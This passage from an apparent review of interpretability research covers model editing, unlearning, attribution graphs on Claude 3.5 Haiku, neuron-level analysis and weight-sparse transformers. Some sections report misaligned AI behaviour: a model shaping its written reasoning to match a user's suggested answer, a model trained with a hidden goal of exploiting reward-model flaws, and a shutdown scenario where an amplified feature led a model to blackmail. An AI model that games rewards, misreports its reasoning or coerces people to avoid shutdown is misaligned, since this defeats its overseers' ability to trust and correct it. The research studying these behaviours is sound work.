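Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the researchers reassigned 16 or 64 individual athletes to the wrong sport. In multiple-choice questions, only the models edited in those layers adopted the new sport to a meaningful extent.

They then tested whether the edits had removed the original facts or only hidden them. They retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of these athletes and asked about the other half. If an edit only blocks access to the facts, restoring access for some athletes should restore it for the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, edits to the whole model or to random parts resisted retraining nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers, so the experiment is better evidence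 against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the information returned with any method, so the test could not distinguish between them.

Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by output tracing, they could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from some early layers. They were least able to decode it after edits to the lookup layers, although in Gemma-2-9B updating the whole model worked about as well.

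Forgotten facts can also return without retraining. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which developers remove everything a chatbot knows about poisonous mushrooms. A user could put the information back by pasting a document into the prompt. The post also argues that removing facts does not remove a harmful goal, since a model could still persuade people that foraging is safe.

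### Circuits that move during training

Even an accurate map describes the model only as it was before the update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through fine-tuning, using 15 datasets. In most runs they trained the model on one task while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They measured how far a circuit had moved by its circuit distance,

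$$CD = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\text{before}}(e) - I_{\text{after}}(e) \right|,$$

where $I(e)$ is the size of the change in the output when edge $e$ is patched.

Attention circuits usually moved much more than MLP circuits. In units of $10^{-5}$, the distance for continuing a repeated sequence was 1.65 in attention and 0.84 in MLP blocks. For zsRE, a set of factual questions, it was 1.20 and 0.41. Part of this gap may arise because the distance formula adds up edges, and a transformer has many more attention components than MLP components. One exception was a task about gendered pronouns, where the MLP circuit moved slightly more. Circuits moved even when the researchers trained only on examples that the model already answered correctly.

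If a task's circuit changes during training, training only the current circuit may freeze parts the task would later need. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing training only the 800 weight matrices in a task's circuit with training 800 random matrices in the same proportion of attention to MLP. On arithmetic, both methods beat training the whole model, but training the circuit was not substantially better than training the random selection, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights. When the researchers varied the number of matrices from 500 to 4,000, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with either selection. They report that training the circuit worked best with 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but that is nearly 80% of the model's components.

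Researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the finished version, then went back to the original model and trained only the parts in that circuit. Accuracy was substantially better than with the circuit mapped before fine-tuning, both on arithmetic and on the task they wanted to preserve. This supports the idea that the earlier map was out of date, but the method saves no work because it requires full fine-tuning first.

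Chen and colleagues argue that localisation has looked successful because researchers mostly tested it on factual knowledge, which depends on the more stable MLP circuits. To check this, they trained a model to forget either hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark or how to continue repeated sequences.

| Task to forget | Parts updated | Wrong answers on that task | Right answers on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
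| Hazardous biology | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Hazardous biology | Random parts | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Hazardous biology | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated sequences | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated sequences | Random parts | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated sequences | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit's lead over random parts was larger for biology, as the researchers predicted, but still only about two percentage points. For biology, updating the whole model preserved slightly more of the other task than updating the circuit did.

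### Separating what to forget from what to keep

A part that supports an unwanted behaviour may also support a useful one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, look for such overlaps by extracting one circuit for the material to forget and another for a task to keep. They patch in both directions to determine which connections act as AND gates and which as OR gates, and then translate both circuits into logical formulas. A solver looks for an assignment that makes

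$$\Phi_{\text{forget}} \wedge \Phi_{\text{keep}} \wedge \neg\, \text{output}_{\text{forget}} \wedge \text{output}_{\text{keep}}$$

true, where 1 means leaving a part alone and 0 means changing it.

Suppose a network can produce an unwanted answer using either part A or part B, and needs both B and C for a useful skill. Removing the answer requires changing A and B, but keeping the skill requires leaving B and C alone, so the two goals conflict at B. CLUE first trains A only to forget. It then trains B both to forget and to preserve the skill, and leaves C frozen.

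The table shows percent accuracy when the researchers removed knowledge about cyberattacks from Zephyr-7B while trying to preserve its ability to classify sentiment. WAGLE is an earlier method that chooses weights by their gradients.

| Method | Weights changed | Cyberattack questions | Sentiment | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 55.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Whole model, same forgetting objective as CLUE | 100% | 32.8 | 63.2 | 35.2 |
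| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7 | 91.0 | 38.8 |

CLUE forgot the most and did best on sentiment, where it exceeded the original model because its training included that task. On the other tasks, it lost almost as much as the whole-model update. It also changed more than half of the weights, so the edit was not very precise. The comparison does not include a random selection of weights of the same size, and the results in *Navigating by Old Maps*, from largely the same team, suggest that one might have done nearly as well.

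Circuits can also help predict which examples will be hard to forget. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first ran an unlearning method to find examples that it erased easily and examples that it did not. They extracted a reference circuit for each group and scored new examples by

$$\frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)},$$

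where $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the similarities of an example's circuit to the easy and hard reference circuits. An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is fairly easy.

On a dataset of invented authors, four unlearning methods had an average effectiveness of 57.8 out of 100 for the standard set of examples, 61.1 for a set with low difficulty scores and 43.7 for a set with high ones. Hard examples relied on longer pathways that ended in later layers. The score could help developers test unlearning methods on difficult cases, but it does not make those cases easier to remove.

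Part of the difficulty may be that different knowledge overlaps inside the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented different knowledge more separately consistently forgot more for the same loss of other abilities. If two abilities share the same parts of a model, locating those parts more accurately can reveal the overlap but cannot prevent a change to one ability from affecting the other.

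### When localisation beats updating the whole model

The case for localisation is strongest when the target is a small set of facts and the edit changes how the model looks them up. Such an edit is more likely to hold when someone rephrases the question. But updating the whole model can remove facts more thoroughly than updating only the parts identified by causal tracing. For skills that depend on attention, such as arithmetic or copying, training a small part of the model may still work better than training all of it, but a random part can work equally well. Comparing a localised update only with a whole-model update therefore cannot show that the location matters.

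Researchers also lack a reliable way to check whether a proposed location is correct. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one attribution method against another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. It instead uses a test model in which the researchers choose which weights will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data. Even a correct location may not determine which weights to train. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats location as one input to that choice and asks whether the choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

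## Tracing the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku on single prompts

Causal tracing and the automated circuit searches start from a task the researcher has chosen, and most of them need a corrupted version of each prompt for comparison. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from one prompt and needs no hypothesis about how the model handles it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier.

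### Building an attribution graph

The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues used on classifiers left the model's MLP blocks in place. The effect of one feature on another through such a block depends on everything else that enters it, so their edges were only approximations. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks with a network whose features have simpler effects on one another. Their method has seven steps:

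1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates all the model's MLP blocks through features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The result is the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and freeze its attention patterns, so that every head keeps copying from the same positions in the same proportions. Also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.
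4. Add an error node for whatever the imitation misses at each layer and token position, so that the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
5. Compute how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
7. Group features with similar roles by hand.

If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes its features $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as

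$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference from the real MLP output and penalises active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised error was 21.7%.

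In step 5, the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight sums the effects of every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These routes are now linear, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. In an invented example, a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a feature for "capital" contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes −0.3, the "Austin" feature receives 2.0 and is active if that exceeds its threshold.

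Pruning counts a node's influence along whole paths, so it can keep a node that has no direct edge to the output. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but a graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge related features into "supernodes". They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

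### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that the state is Texas, or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model say the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and this group both lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route through "Texas" exists alongside a shortcut.

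Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in the original model after they had finished labeling and grouping the features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They then swapped the intermediate step from Texas to California. They found the "California" features by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, because "Dallas" was still in the prompt.

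The swap shows that the features for the state can control the answer, but it does not measure how much of the normal answer depends on them and how much on the shortcut. The researchers also chose how strongly to intervene, and some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token at a time, but it seems to plan rhymes before writing a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line.

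Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the last word only at the line break. Across 25 other poems, the model ended the line with an injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. Still, the poems where they did find these features show that a model can select a later word, and build its sentence to lead to it, before the text shows any sign of that word.

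### Written reasoning and internal steps

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum, at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 produced 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

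When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows no sign that the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The mismatch therefore does not imply that the model intended to mislead.

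A second example is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The model had to compute the cosine of 23423, which it cannot do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written calculation changed to fit it. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 64, changing the suggested answer did not alter the final answer.

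Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts, so the experiments do not show that the method can detect misleading reasoning nobody suspects. They also could not explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention.

### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models. Its training data included fictional research about these flaws, such as a supposed tendency to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Those researchers trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then also exploited others, which suggested that it had a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

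One transcoder feature responded to text about the fictional research. It was also active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried. When they presented the same 100 questions without the dialogue format, it was active in only one. The model had apparently linked the flaws to its role as an assistant.

Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability of an added verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, the model went on to recommend calling the emergency services in 42% of samples and voting in another 56%, and suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. The model's suggestion of chocolate for a soup depended mostly on other features related to cooking, so training had also created a more direct habit that did not need the general goal. Suppressing the features for the flaws still changed that answer to "vegetables".

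The researchers knew the hidden goal before they looked for it. They warn that their method might well miss dangerous reasoning, so finding none would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### How often the graphs are right

The published cases are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts their accounts covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

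Ameisen and colleagues took more systematic measurements, mostly in an 18-layer research model. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

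A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but they diverged more with each layer. Graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

Interventions on features are also weaker evidence than they appear. When attention is frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported results for the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

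### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph passes through features and how much through error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define them as follows. First, take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of any length is

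$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output $t$ that comes from the tokens of the prompt, $E$, and not from error nodes:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}.$$

The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Suppose every node in a chain of four gets 90% of its input from the node or token before it and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.9, but the replacement score is only $0.9^4 = 0.66$, because errors enter at every step.

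The table compares published scores. Zhuo and colleagues tested four ways of choosing which features of a cross-layer transcoder are active. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training such transcoders and reported approximate scores for two smaller models.

| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, one prompt | one per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
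| Anthropic's 18-layer model, same prompt | cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | cross-layer, same number of active features in every layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | cross-layer, features chosen across a batch of tokens | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | cross-layer, JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | cross-layer, strongest features across all layers | 0.617 | 0.902 |
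| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | cross-layer, CLT-Forge | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, excluded prompts with an easy next token. A larger graph can also raise the score. Of the four transcoders Zhuo and colleagues tested, the JumpReLU version imitated the MLP blocks worst but had the second-highest replacement score, probably because it used 452 active features per token while the best version used 360.

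Neither score measures whether the graph is correct. If a transcoder reproduces the output of every MLP block through steps that the model does not take, both scores will be high even though the graph is wrong.

### Describing a substitute

This risk is greater with cross-layer transcoders because their features can skip steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other in turn. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, so it is inaccurate if the original model works that way.

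Training may encourage such shortcuts, since an early feature can contribute to every later layer with little extra penalty. Georg Lange and others argued in a 2026 post that training can therefore push cross-layer transcoders toward unfaithful circuits. Consistent with this concern, Zhuo and colleagues found that the last layer of the Qwen transcoder had an average of only 0.9 active features of its own per token, because features from earlier layers produced part of its output.

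For this reason, interventions should take place in the original model. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. They changed features and transplanted parts of circuits, but only in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. Their results show that this substitute can be controlled through its features, which is weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

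The substitute can also be too incomplete to explain a response. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal.

A graph normally leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. To find out why the model invents an answer, a researcher must identify the features missing from the graph, for instance by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictitious "Michael Batkin".

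### Explaining attention

Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but the graph then omits why a head attended to one token rather than another. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that a head attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 would omit the circuit's central step in the same way, since its S-inhibition heads work by redirecting attention.

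Features can in principle explain attention too. A head compares a vector $x_q$ at the position that is looking with a vector $x_k$ at the position it might look at. If each vector is a sum of feature activations $a$ times directions $v$, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j.$$

Attention heads are hard to explain because there are so many feature pairs to consider. With 235 active features at each position, there can be about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Several heads may also share a single function, so explaining each head alone could be misleading.

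In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds the results to attribution graphs. The extension is not yet standard. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 software and list attention attribution as an important next step.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the same behaviour can involve different features on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. The transcoder had split the concept into many narrower features.

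Weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, could give a more general picture. The direct weight $V_{st}$ from a source to a target measures how closely what the source writes matches what the target reads. But millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. To filter out this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the features are active together:

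$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) brings out many more interpretable connections, but it leaves out effects that pass through attention. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time as the other.

These connections can help researchers choose which feature to change. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to "green" and favour green-related words. When a model was answering a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mainly feeds features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

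To test the idea more widely, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most, 0.446 when also given the words each feature makes more likely, and 0.355 when given each feature's downstream connections as well. The connections clearly helped, but the predictions were still far from reliable, and ten groups is a small sample.

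The researchers also applied the approach to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, an AI assistant about to be shut down has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the only one that led the model to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

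### Neurons instead of learned features

Transcoders are worth using only if a model's own neurons are too hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, though they expected graphs of neurons to be useful as well. In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata goes much further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly.

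According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions usually started with one and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each neuron can have two "poles", one for positive output and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but he warns that the number depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single function.

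A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Predicting a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

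Telling texts that strongly activate a neuron from random ones is a fairly easy test. The repair result is stronger evidence because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model depends on from the neuron. But the repair result covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the case by examining what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. Its output favours "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which links prompts that otherwise seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.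 Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

The main objection so far concerns how many neurons a graph would need. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both figures are well above the 7.8% for the Qwen model. Because larger models have more neurons, the largest Gemma still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

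Even the Qwen result leaves 320 neurons per token in every layer, whereas Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder, trained for a smaller Qwen model, used 360 features per token in total across all 36 layers. That transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, so its graphs are smaller partly because more of the computation is in error nodes. Using neurons avoids the risk of describing a substitute for the model, but a graph of neurons is harder to read and still needs a separate explanation of attention. Other researchers use components of the model's weights as a third kind of node.

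## Training a model to have small circuits

Developers normally train a language model only to predict text, so nothing in training encourages computation that people can read. Attribution graphs get around this by describing a more readable substitute for part of the model. Another option is to change the training so that the model's own graph is small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all of a model's weights to zero. Other methods retrain existing models, which takes much less compute but makes it less certain that the resulting graph describes the original model.

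### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A weight is a number in one of the matrices that connect a model's parts. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every entry, or channel, of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons and channels.

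The graph of such a model can be much finer than a graph of heads and MLP blocks. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads or writes a channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model must follow the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". For each task they learned a mask that removes as many nodes as possible, replacing each removed node with its average over the training data. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right token. They avoided patching between paired prompts because it would miss the nodes that track the variable's name, which both prompts share.

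At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted Python equally well. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured size. They counted edges but pruned nodes, and in a dense model an edge connects nearly every pair of neighbouring nodes left after pruning. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely harmed the sparse model's performance on the task.

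Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

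1. The first MLP block reads the token that opens the string. One of its neurons, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of mark. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. The head's query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the classifier as its value, so it copies the type of the mark to the last token.
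4. This value determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

For example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then receives $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or about 88%, of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single mark.

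This account describes single weights, while the account of GPT-2's name-completion circuit describes only whole heads. The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to unrelated things in other Python code.

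### Counting brackets and predicting new errors

Another task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is a list inside a list. The model has to know how many brackets are open. According to Gao and colleagues, it estimates this with an average:

1. The embedding of each "[" token writes to three channels of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all tokens, so it averages the detectors over the whole text. It writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth.
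3. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. It has an effect only when the depth is above a threshold, and then it favours "]]".

If $b_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, the estimated depth after $n$ tokens is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i.$$

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes "]]". A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model would wrongly write "]". An unmatched "[" in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite error. If the text had two opening brackets in 12 tokens, the average would be 0.17 and the model would write "]]" instead of "]".

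Both errors occurred. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]", and long nested lists made it write only "]". The second error occurred in both the full model and the pruned circuit, and it closely tracked the depth channel's activity.

These errors are stronger evidence for the circuit than the model's correct answers. A model that counted brackets exactly would also close short lists correctly, but only one that averaged them would be expected to get longer lists wrong. The prediction also came from reading the graph, before anyone had used such inputs to select nodes. By contrast, a circuit selected for its performance on a set of prompts will perform well on them even if the model works differently.

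Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse models. This is weaker evidence that dense models also average brackets, because small models might fail on long lists for other reasons, and the close match with a depth channel is evidence only about the sparse model.

The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues removed some of its redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They chose only three simple-looking circuits to examine in this detail and spent about a day on each.

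### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, and two of the three did on a third task.

However, pruning also found circuits for things the model does not do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she" correctly, took only about 10 nodes. Even so, the nonsense circuit cannot describe anything the model learned to do.

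Some nodes also changed their function. In a circuit that chose between a full stop and a question mark, one node distinguished questions from statements, but in the complete model the same node did not.

Another test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. The complete model got 81% of prompts right when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of them failed almost completely on same-gender prompts, which means they were reversing the second person's gender, unlike the complete model.

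These results concern the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that using their average values might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues used averages but acknowledge that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing. Their bracket experiment is less open to Drori's objection because they checked the long-list prediction in the unpruned model.

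A reply to Drori's post suggests a harder test, in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an optimiser then chooses which of the others to ablate to do the most damage. Ablating all the other nodes at once can make a false circuit look good if their effects cancel out. The optimiser could disrupt that cancellation by ablating only some of them.

### What a single weight does

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could predict where a weight matters in any text. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model propose up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions, for what those tokens have in common. One rule was that the token is "import"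 or "from".

To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule was true, and then everywhere except where it was false. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

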